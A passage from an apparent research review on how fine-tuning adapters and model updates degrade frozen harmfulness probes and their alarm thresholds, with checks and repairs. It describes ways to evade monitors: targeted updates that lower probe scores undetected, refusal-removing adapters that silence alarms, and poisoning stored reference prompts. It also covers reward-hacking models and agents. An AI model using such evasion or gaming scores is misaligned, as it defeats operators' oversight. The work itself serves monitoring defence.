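AUROC can also understate the damage at the low false-positive rates that providers use. Duan measured the share of positive examples each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold reset on the altered model. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in the share caught, and the median harmfulness probe lost 10 points in that share. These numbers are rough because a typical test set has about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a small change in AUROC means a probe still works well,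 even when the threshold is reset.

### Runtime adapters and merged ones

The two middle rows of the first table are nearly identical, which matters for a shared server. In exact arithmetic, an adapter gives the same model whether or not it is merged into the base weights, since xW + xAB = x(W + AB). On real hardware the rounding differs slightly. Duan included the merged versions to check whether that affects a probe, and it doesn't. The median difference between matched cells was 0.0000, and only three of the 720 pairs had a big drop in one version but not the other.

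One consequence is that leaving the base model's weights untouched, as a multi-LoRA server does, gives a probe no protection.

The result also lets a provider test a probe offline, on a merged copy of one tenant's model, and expect the same answer on the shared server. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuned models therefore also count as evidence about multi-LoRA serving, and most of the evidence comes from such experiments. Each of Duan's conditions involves a single adapter, so the benchmark doesn't cover batches that mix several. Mixing should add nothing beyond rounding error, because the server applies each request's own A and B matrices only to that request's row.

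### Is the information still there?

Fitting a new probe to the altered model shows whether the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts has moved or been lost. Duan did this in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. If the old probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with the median recovery would reach 0.948.

Shire and Kim found much the same across 16 comparisons of a model before and after a change, six of them LoRA runs. Probes fitted to the changed model separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the original probes had, with a median change in AUROC of +0.002. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve this distinction, and a provider with labelled examples can usually recover it by retraining the probe.

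Deliberately removing safety training may have a different effect. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* sorts altered models by how many standard deviations still separate their clusters of activations. The separation was only 0.5 to 1.4 in models without safety training, such as the Dolphin family. It was 3.33 in a version of Llama 3.1 with weights edited to suppress refusals, and the edit also greatly changed the refusal direction (its cosine with the original was 0.30). A similar edit to Gemma-2-9b left a separation of 4.54 and a cosine of 0.84.

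DarkIdol, an example of the fourth kind, is a fine-tuned model that complied with 97% of the requests in the test. It kept both its separation, at 5.45, and its direction, so a check of its activations would not reveal the tampering. This is good for a harmfulness probe, because the activations it needs are intact even though the model rarely refuses.

Lee and colleagues found that checkpoints without safety training separate harmful prompts from benign ones almost as well as their safety-trained successors. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* is hard to reconcile with this finding because it puts plain base models in the group whose separation collapsed. The two papers may have measured different things, since the direction along which a model refuses is not necessarily the direction a fitted harmfulness probe uses.

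Duan's response-side probes, which read the model's answers, lost more AUROC than the prompt-side probes in a 12-cell comparison (0.082 versus 0.030). Twelve cells are too few to establish the size of the gap, but one would expect a gap in this direction on a live server, where the adapted model also writes the answers that the probe reads.

### How many adapters is 720 cells?

The LoRA rate of 43.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 47.0%, but the calculation treats the 720 cells as independent when they come from only six trained adapters, three for each model. Each adapter appears at six layers and in four tasks, and each of those combinations has five probes with largely the same training data. The merged cells reuse the same six adapters, and QLoRA adds two. The interval describes how reliably Duan measured these adapters, and it can't be used to estimate what share of a provider's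 thousands of tenants would have a stale probe.

Retraining the same adapter with a different random seed also changes the probe's performance somewhat. Duan trained safety adapters from three seeds and found that the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. Duan takes this as evidence that the damage didn't come from one unlucky run, which seems right. But 0.024 is about two thirds of the median AUROC loss from LoRA, so the probe could perform noticeably differently for two customers with identical data.

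The adapters' rank of 16 is typical, matching the median that Kliukovkin found among public adapters. Their training data are less typical, because two of the three adapters per model were deliberately trained to change behaviour that a probe monitors, and none was trained for professional work, as a hospital's or a law firm's adapter would be. The models are also small, at 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Duan acknowledges that results from two models can't establish what happens on others.

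The averages also weight every layer equally, including layers that a provider would never choose. Adapters make the probes perform worse at most depths, with QLoRA doing the most damage around the middle layers, so choosing a good layer would probably help but not solve the problem.

### Why do other studies find larger or smaller losses?

Later experiments agree that adapters usually cost a frozen probe some AUROC, but they disagree by a factor of about ten on how much.

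Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found the largest losses. They froze probes that separate unsafe from safe XSTest prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The paper is mainly about a new kind of probe meant to survive such changes, but it also tested standard linear probes, which lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUROC (one point is 0.01) on the smaller model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the larger. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.3 points on the larger model, in line with Duan, but by 2.3 to 3.6 on the smaller one, mostly at a single layer.

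In a study mainly about thresholds, Shire and Kim trained nine rank-16 adapters on Mistral-7B and found the smallest change in AUROC, a median of about −0.009. None of the nine runs left a stale probe by Duan's criteria. The worst run came close, with a change of −0.047, and one of its five probes was stale when judged alone. The training conversations for that run and two others on the same dataset contained some of the test prompts, so these three results are less trustworthy than the other six.

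| Study | Model | Training of the changed model | Test prompts | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B | LoRA or QLoRA on refusals | XSTest | −0.048 to −0.098 (means) |
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA on general, safety or privacy data | four tasks | −0.037 (median) |
| Shire and Kim | Mistral-7B | LoRA on general or safety data | Aegis 2.0 | −0.009 (median) |
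| Tsatsos | four models, 7B to 32B | full fine-tuning by the developers | XSTest | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The methods differ in ways that could affect the results. Shire and Kim report results at the layer where the probe worked best before the change, which is the layer a provider would use, while the other two LoRA studies pool six fixed layers. In Shire and Kim's comparisons of released models, the worst loss was 0.106 across all layers but at most 0.006 at the chosen layers. They also trained their probes on more data (3,200 prompts, versus fewer than 600 for Duan's) and used stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise. With the software's default regularization, the worst loss across all layers rose from 0.106 to 0.157.

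The token position that a probe reads may also matter. Duan used the activation of the prompt's last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position as a check, one model's probe lost 0.048, far more than any probe had lost at the chosen layers before the switch. They also chose new layers and settings for this check, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position.

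None of this explains why Bakker and Louizos's results differ from Duan's. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest, the same six layers and adapters trained on refusals. Yet XSTest probes were the most stable of Duan's four, with median losses of 0.001 to 0.010 in the repair grid, while Bakker and Louizos report mean losses of 0.048 to 0.081 on that model. A few very bad layers could raise the mean but not the median. If one layer in six lost 0.30 and the rest lost nothing, the mean loss would be 0.05 and the median zero. That might explain some of the difference, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

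Shire and Kim compared their result with the other two and concluded that they can't explain the gap, because their experiments can't separate the effects of the model, the data, the task and the amount of training. That seems right. A provider that used one of these studies to estimate its own losses could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction.

The evidence doesn't support leaving small fine-tuning jobs unchecked, because more training didn't consistently make the probe's losses larger. Shire and Kim predicted that the AUROC loss would grow as they trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps, but the prediction failed. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, doubling the number of examples made the losses slightly larger with QLoRA and smaller with LoRA. On the 7B model, the loss from LoRA training was 8.1 points with 256 examples and 5.1 with 512.

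Model size looks somewhat more promising as a guide to how much performance a probe will lose. Probes lost more on the 3B model than on the 7B model in all of Bakker and Louizos's settings, and Tsatsos found almost no loss on models of up to 32 billion parameters. But the first result compares only two models from one family, and the second involves a different kind of training. None of the studies in this group tested adapters on a model as large as those that providers sell.

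### Does it help to train the probe earlier?

The model that tenants adapt has usually already gone through several rounds of training. Its developer first pretrains it to continue text, then trains it to chat and refuse harmful requests. A provider with access to the earlier checkpoints could train its probe on any of them.

*The Base Case*, an anonymous October 2026 submission to ACL Rolling Review, reports that probes trained on the pretrained checkpoint hold up best after later training, including fine-tuning. As Shire and Kim describe it, the study trained probes at each training stage of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then applied every probe unchanged to the other stages and to fine-tuned versions of the final model. The probes' rankings of prompts held up, but their thresholds drifted.

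The finding is a little surprising, since more training separates the pretrained checkpoint from the monitored model than any later checkpoint. One possible reason is that a probe fitted to the pretrained checkpoint can use only features learned in pretraining, which later training may leave largely unchanged, while a probe fitted to the chat model may also pick up features that recent safety training added. That is a guess, but it fits Lee and colleagues' evidence that the distinction between harmful and benign comes mostly from pretraining. A provider can try this with little effort, at least with open models, because it needs no new labels, only a pass of the old training prompts through an earlier checkpoint.

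Other studies of developers' own training also found that rankings often survive it. In Shire and Kim's main experiment, across 16 updates between public checkpoints, AUROC at the chosen layer never changed by more than 0.006. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous paper, reports less favourable results for frozen probes. It followed them through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compared them at each stage with a freshly fitted probe. According to Shire and Kim, most of the gap between the frozen and fresh probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. This stage most resembles the training of customers' adapters, which commonly learn the same way.

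Das and Fioretto were more cautious in *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on privacy guardrails. They trained probes on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its chat version. Shire and Kim report that accuracy fell at most layers, and that Das and Fioretto advise retraining the probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates.

On the same pair of models, however, the AUROC of Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe went from 0.909 to 0.913. The two results are compatible, because a shift common to all the scores can lower accuracy without changing AUROC. The probe's subject may matter too, given how badly privacy probes did in Duan's benchmark. Retraining the probe after every fine-tune is sound advice for a company with one model, but a company with thousands of adapters would need thousands of probes, each trained on labelled examples run through its own tenant's model.

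### A monitor that learns from adapters

The alternative is to train a monitor on some adapters and hope that it works on new ones. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried this for *reward hacking*, in which a model games the way its answers are scored instead of doing the task. For each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B), they trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking.

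As the model writes, their monitor passes activations from several layers through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation by a few active features. A linear classifier turns the features into a probability of reward hacking for every token. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and raises a flag if the average reaches 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on adapters it had not been trained on, whose own training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as correct. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad answers the monitor catches. A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1.

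| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unseen) | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% (unseen) | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% (unseen) | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% (unseen) | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (used to train the monitor) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor carried over well to adapters it had not seen in training. On Qwen, it did better on every unseen adapter than on the hack adapter from its training, so unfamiliarity clearly did not limit its performance there. Its lowest score on an unseen adapter was 0.760, on Llama with 5% bad data. That may be the most realistic case, since a customer's dataset is more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them.

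This is an easy test of transfer, however. Every unseen adapter was trained on a blend of the two datasets used to train the monitor, so these adapters probably lie between the two extremes in its training data, while a hospital's adapter might not. The classifier's labels also record which adapter an activation came from, not whether that particular answer was a hack, so it may partly have learned to recognise the adapter. A new tenant's harmless adapter could then resemble the hack adapter for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. F1 at a fixed threshold depends on both ranking and calibration, so these scores can't be compared with the AUROC losses in the other studies.

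A related paper, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied such monitors to agents that act in simulated households and online shops. Agents with adapters trained on reward-hacking examples also chose reward-hacking actions, especially where the environment offered a shortcut to the reward. The paper found that activations alone were not enough, so it combines the activation scores with information about the decision the agent faces.

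## Does an alarm threshold set on the base model keep its false alarm rate?

If an adapter shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, the probe still ranks prompts equally well, but it can raise far too many alarms, or far too few, at a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an adapter adds half a standard deviation to every score, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless average, and 3.4% of harmless prompts set off the alarm, assuming scores are normally distributed. With a shift of a full standard deviation, the margin falls to 1.33 and the false alarm rate rises to 9.2%.

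| Shift in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms per million harmless prompts | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 400 | 37% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 2,300 | 57% |
| none | 1% | 10,000 | 75% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 34,000 | 88% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 95% |

AUROC stays at 0.983 in every row, where harmful and harmless scores move together. If the adapter raised only the harmless scores by half a standard deviation, false alarms would more than triple, but AUROC would fall only to about 0.961. That is less than half the drop Duan counts as big.

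The same half-point shift multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is stricter, because a normal curve thins out faster further into its tail. False alarms rise by a factor of 2.5 when the target rate is 5%, 3.4 when it is 1% and 4.8 when it is 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues chose for their exchange classifier. Providers want low false alarm rates, so they tend to use the strict thresholds that a shift affects most.

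### One frozen threshold, sixteen model updates

Shire and Kim measured how far thresholds drift. They trained a linear probe on a public model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to a successor of that model. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. Seven of the updates start from a pretrained model, and six of those turn it into a chat model. The other nine are new versions of chat models or single steps in a chat model's training.

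A 1% threshold depends on so few scores that a different sample of calibration prompts would change it. The results therefore average over 1,000 redraws of the prompts in each case and five versions of each probe.

The threshold's false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases (it failed closed) and fell by more than half in one (it failed open). The table shows eight of the 18 cases.

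| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (WildGuardMix prompts) | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
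| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's ratio of 17.4 differs from 15.12/1.01 because it is an average of the ratios from the individual redraws. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction of any case. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes is stale.

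The probe also caught more harmful prompts in every case that failed closed, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Before the Mistral update, 100,000 prompts would produce about 1,010 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so about one flag in 26 would be correct. After the update, the same number of prompts would produce about 15,100 false alarms and 79 correct ones, or about one correct flag in 190. In a cascade, the larger model's workload would rise about fifteenfold.

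Failing open, where the monitor misses more harmful prompts, is worse and probably harder to notice, because the operator's own records would show fewer alarms and fewer complaints. When Mistral's chat model went from v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Only one of the 18 cases failed open, so we can't estimate how common the failure is.

Whether an update raises or lowers the false-positive rate may depend on how the probe reads the prompt. The main experiment averaged activations over the prompt's tokens. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead, three of the nine chat-side updates failed open and none failed closed. The chat version of the Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 update slightly more than doubled the false-positive rate with averaging, but cut it to slightly less than half with the last position. Whether the position or the layer caused the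 reversal, a provider can't assume that an update that causes too many false alarms with one probe will do the same with another.

A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, didn't avoid the problem. It failed closed in seven of the nine cases tested, compared with eight for the linear probe. Measures of overall similarity between the old and new models were little help either. One measure never fell below 0.993 (where 1 means identical) between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, yet false alarms tripled. Running the same Mistral weights on two different types of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%, so the GPU doesn't explain the problem.

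With a looser target of 5%, five cases failed closed instead of ten, which fits the arithmetic above. The other five had been close to the doubling line, with ratios between 2.1 and 3.2. But a looser target isn't always safer. In Shire and Kim's stricter test of whether the miss exceeds noise, six of seven updates failed at 5%, compared with two at 1%. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts typically misses its target by about 0.3 percentage points even when the model never changes, and that noise hides moderate drift.

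It is uncertain how much of this applies to tenants' adapters, because a model release can change more than the weights. Five of the 16 updates, including the one that failed open, also changed settings that an adapter leaves alone, such as how the model encodes word positions. In three updates, the text around the user's prompt also changed, and in the updates from pretrained models, the chat models read prompts without their usual chat format. Tenants' standard prompts could have a similar effect, but their adapters would not cause it.

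The starting model may also matter. Eight of the nine cases that began with a pretrained model and used raw prompts failed closed, while only three of the other nine failed in either direction. The raw prompts could explain part of that gap. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* also found that the threshold moved less when the updated model had already been trained for chat. Most tenants adapt a chat-trained model, so the ratios of 7 and 17 are probably too pessimistic for them.

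### Nine adapters on one Mistral model

Shire and Kim's experiment with nine Mistral-7B adapters is the closest to a multi-LoRA server. Starting from the pretrained model, they trained on Alpaca, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF for 25, 100 and 400 steps each. Alpaca contains general instructions and answers, while the other two datasets are meant to make models safer. They then applied the base model's probe and 1% threshold to every second layer. The adapters usually lowered the probe's AUROC only slightly.

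The second column below gives the false-positive rate at the worst layer as a multiple of the target. The next two give the length of d, the average shift in the activations of harmless prompts at layer 12, and its cosine with the probe's weight vector w. Each entry of the activation is measured in its own standard deviations. Length times cosine gives the average movement along w.

| Adapter | False positives ÷ target, worst layer | Length of d | Cosine with w | Movement along w | Change in harmful prompts flagged (points) |
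|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 25 steps | 1.6 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +4 |
| Alpaca, 100 steps | 1.4 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3 |
| Alpaca, 400 steps | 0.7–2.6 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +3 |
| HH-harmless, 25 steps | 34.3 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.49 | +38 |
| HH-harmless, 100 steps | 12.3 | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.32 | +22 |
| HH-harmless, 400 steps | 10–15 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.32 | +21 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 steps | 21.3 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.09 | +27 |
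| PKU-SafeRLHF, 100 steps | 10.5 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.78 | +11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 400 steps | 10–15 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.16 | +19 |

(Ranges cover 95% of the redraws.)

The safety adapters changed the threshold's false-positive rate far more than the general Alpaca adapters did. At 25 steps, the threshold at their worst layer flagged 21% to 34% of harmless prompts, against a target of 1%. Other layers showed the gap too, and averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale, the safety adapters missed the target by 5.4 to 7.0 times as much as the Alpaca adapters did.

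The table also shows that direction can matter more than distance. The 25-step Alpaca adapter moved harmless prompts further than any safety adapter trained for 100 or 400 steps, but almost none of that movement was along w. The safety displacements are also nearly at right angles to w, with cosines of 0.035 to 0.059. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only 0.012, so safety training moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side about three to five times as far as a random displacement of the same length would typically move them along w. The six safety adapters rank in the same order by movement along w as by the rise in harmful prompts flagged, as one would expect if harmful and harmless scores were rising together.

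Shire and Kim suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training makes the probe score harmless prompts as more harmful. If this holds more widely, the tenants who do the most safety training will trigger the most false alarms.

The results for each dataset were worst at 25 steps, when the average displacement was also longest, although they had predicted that longer training would do more damage. They don't explain why the displacement shrinks afterwards.

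Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The ranges reflect variation between samples of prompts, not between training runs. By step 400, training on HH-harmless had included 763 of the test prompts. The pattern held when every overlapping prompt was removed, and it also appears in the PKU-SafeRLHF adapters, which saw none of the test prompts. The broad contrast between safety and general training therefore looks sound for this model. The experiment does not show whether the contrast would be as large for a chat model that already has safety training. It also used no legal or medical data, so the effect of such data is untested.

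### Adapters that silence the alarm

Training on harmful answers seems to push scores the other way. With the adapters that Lee and colleagues used to remove refusals, the frozen probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.750 in all 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. But with its old threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72, where guessing would get 50%.

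A second test, with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, shows that the probe can fail by missing harmful prompts. A probe that flags nothing would score 33% on this test, compared with 67% for one that flags everything. On all four models tested, accuracy fell to 35% or lower at some layer in at least one run, so the probe had almost stopped raising alarms.

The study used the probe's default threshold, the score at which a prompt is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, rather than one chosen for a target false positive rate. A provider aiming for 1% false positives would normally set a higher threshold, which would miss at least as many harmful prompts after the same fall in scores.

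Some of Lee and colleagues' data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Shire and Kim used for safety training, but Lee and colleagues took harmful answers from it. Their scores fell where Shire and Kim's rose. The two experiments also used different models and token positions, so the training answers may not explain all of the reversal. An adapter that stops a model from refusing may also stop the probe from detecting harmful content. In that case, a provider can't rely on either defence to work when the other fails.

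### Predicting the new rate from a mean and a spread

A shift alone doesn't explain most of the changes in Shire and Kim's data. The spread of the harmless scores matters too, because a wider distribution puts more of its tail above the threshold. Shire and Kim combined the two in what they call a two-moment model. If the harmless scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score s with

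s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the threshold T. In other words, it keeps the shape of the old distribution but stretches it to the new width and slides it to the new centre.

Suppose an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. A prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, just above the threshold of 2.33. Every prompt that used to score at least 1.525 now sets off the alarm. If scores are normally distributed, that is 6.4% of prompts, compared with 3.4% if only the mean had changed and 2.6% if only the standard deviation had.

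Before scoring any of the nine chat-side updates, the researchers committed to predictions about how well the full model would work. It matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% for a model with only the shift. Many of those combinations were easy to predict because their rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 whose rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was within that factor of the actual change in 17 and the shift-only model in nine.

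The calculation explains the change but does not predict it, because it uses the new mean and spread of scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. It does show that a frozen threshold goes wrong mostly because the mean and spread of the scores change, a simple pattern that repairs can exploit.

### A check that needs no harmful prompts

A provider can use the same two numbers to check an updated model. It needs the harmless prompts from which it set the threshold, and it has to run them through the new model. Shire and Kim's *estimated-rate check* then treats the scores as normally distributed and calculates

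G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The bottom of the fraction estimates the old false-positive rate and the top estimates the new one. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 6.4% divided by 1%, or about 6.4, so it would warn. It's called label-free because nobody has to label anything new.

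They tested it on prompts not used in the estimate, across 156 combinations of update and layer, using only the updates that start from a pretrained model.

| Check | Real failures flagged | Unharmed cases correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| general test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

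The AUROC rule is close to useless for this purpose. The general test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which looks for any difference between two distributions) has the opposite weakness. It can flag a change that barely affects the false alarm rate, because scores can change a good deal without many of them crossing the threshold.

Counting alarms on the stored prompts did about as well as the formula, without assuming a shape for the score distribution. The formula has an advantage when prompts are scarce. With 200 stored prompts, a 1% threshold depends on about two scores, while the mean and standard deviation use all 200. In tests at that size, the formula separated failures from unharmed cases better than counting did.

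The estimated-rate check seems good at catching large failures and less dependable for mild drift. On the nine adapters, it flagged 95.9% of the failures, most of which were large and caused by safety training, and correctly passed 98.8% of the rest. On the Alpaca adapters, where a typical redraw had only one or two damaged layers, it caught about one in nine. When the HH-harmless test prompts that had leaked into training were removed, the share of unharmed layers it passed on the safety adapters fell to 78.4%, for reasons that were not identified.

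The estimated-rate check also can't show whether the probe still catches harmful prompts, no matter how much harmless data it uses. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who knew the probe, controlled the update, and tried to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts without affecting anything else. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack worked in three of five attempts. In those three, the probe's detection rate for that category fell by at least ten percentage points, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check gave a warning.

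A private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed every successful attack. But this test was designed after the attacks were seen, and it was not tried against an attacker who expected it. The attacks also relied on knowing the provider's probe, which a tenant normally would not, so most providers face weaker opponents. Still, the test needs so few harmful prompts that there is little reason to check harmless prompts alone.

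### A threshold also belongs to its traffic

An alarm rate can miss its target even when the model has not changed, as with the Gemini probe and its cybersecurity questions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on harmless traffic from a different source.

An alarm threshold often fails to keep its false alarm rate even when the model stays the same. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold set for 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%) on the same model. Chance alone would produce that many less than 0.2% of the time. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, then tested it on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. A probe transferred from another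 model flagged 31% of them, and a probe built on the model itself flagged 27%, so most of the excess came from the change of prompts.

New traffic and new weights can combine to raise the false alarm rate. Tsatsos applied his probes at their default threshold to requests from OR-Bench that sound dangerous but are harmless. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models trained from those base models.

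A check on general traffic can miss a rise in false alarms on safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. In Shire and Kim's experiment, after the base model was updated from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen threshold flagged ordinary harmless prompts 1.17 times as often as before, well within their limits. It flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble dangerous requests, 2.18 times as often. A tenant whose users have good reasons to ask about poisons or software exploits could therefore get twice as many false alarms while the rate on the provider's own test prompts stayed within limits.

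## Can a probe be repaired, or built to survive adapters, without new labels?

The cheapest repair leaves the probe alone and moves its threshold. Shire and Kim tested it with the 1,000 harmless prompts that had set the original threshold. The procedure is short:

1. Run the stored prompts through the changed model.
2. Score their activations with the frozen probe.
3. Set the new threshold where 1% of those scores reach it, at about the tenth-highest.

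The provider doesn't have to label anything, because it already knows these prompts are harmless. But it must have kept the prompts themselves, since their old scores are no use here.

In all nine cases where Shire and Kim report resetting the threshold, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting it on fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked about as well, giving 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. These figures are averages over many redraws, and a single reset on 1,000 prompts will still miss the target by about 0.3 percentage points, as the original threshold did.

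The nine cases were all updates from pretrained models, but the re-set also worked in a test with adapters. Shire and Kim trained rank-1 adapters to push every score up or down by a chosen amount, and in all 30 runs the range of rates that the re-set produced included the target.

Resetting the threshold controls only false alarms. The worst Mistral update had raised detection from 40% to 79% along with the false alarms. With the new threshold, the probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update. In most of the other cases, detection stayed near its old level or improved.

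How much detection a re-set restores depends on the kind of damage. In the earlier two-number example, an adapter that shifted all activations by one unit against w cut the share of harmful prompts flagged from 75% to 37%. A re-set would lower the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33 and restore the 75%. The 60° rotation, however, leaves the distribution of harmless scores unchanged, so a re-set would keep the threshold at 2.33. The false-positive rate would be on target, but the probe would still catch only 20% of harmful prompts. The re-set also didn't undo Shire and Kim's successful targeted attacks, which still lowered the probe's detection rate for the targeted category by at least ten points.

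### Who can write to the reference set?

The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic on which the provider wants to hit the target rate. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that re-setting a threshold on harmless prompts from a different source left the rate off target. A threshold for a company that sells security tools would therefore work better if it were set on that company's own harmless requests. But then the company, or anyone who can send requests through its product, can influence which prompts are stored.

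Tampering with very few stored prompts is enough to undermine the re-set. Shire and Kim replaced a few of the 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. Five replacements lowered detection after the re-set by at least ten points in four of the nine cases. With ten, the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in every case. The re-set places the threshold at the tenth-highest stored score, so ten very high scores push it above the scores of every harmless prompt and nearly every harmful one.

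*Quantile transfer* uses unlabelled traffic instead of a harmless reference set. It measures the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold before the update, then sets a new threshold so that the same share scores above it afterwards. This worked as long as harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic, with false positives at 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

Quantile transfer goes wrong when the share of harmful traffic changes. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts and 40% of harmful ones. With 1% harmful traffic, it flags about 1.4% of all prompts, and quantile transfer keeps that rate fixed. If harmful prompts grow to 5% of traffic, the threshold must rise to keep the rate at 1.4%, so the repair would weaken the monitor just as an attack began. In Shire and Kim's test of this change, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts at 5% harmful traffic, and 4% to 7%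 at 25%. A provider can avoid this problem by running one stored batch of requests through both models.

Another shortcut is to rescale and shift the old threshold to match the new mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 becomes 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.2, or 3.30. This needs fewer prompts, but it relies on the score distribution keeping its shape. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of monitor, which scores a prompt by its similarity to other prompts. On Qwen2.5, detection fell to nearly zero at layers 4 to 26.

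### Mapping activations back to the base model

A new threshold can't help when the harmful and harmless activations have separated along a new direction. *Realignment* tries to undo the change before the probe reads anything:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both the base model and the adapted one, and save each prompt's two activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A and a vector c so that Ah′ + c comes as close as possible to h, where h′ is the adapted model's activation and h the base model's.
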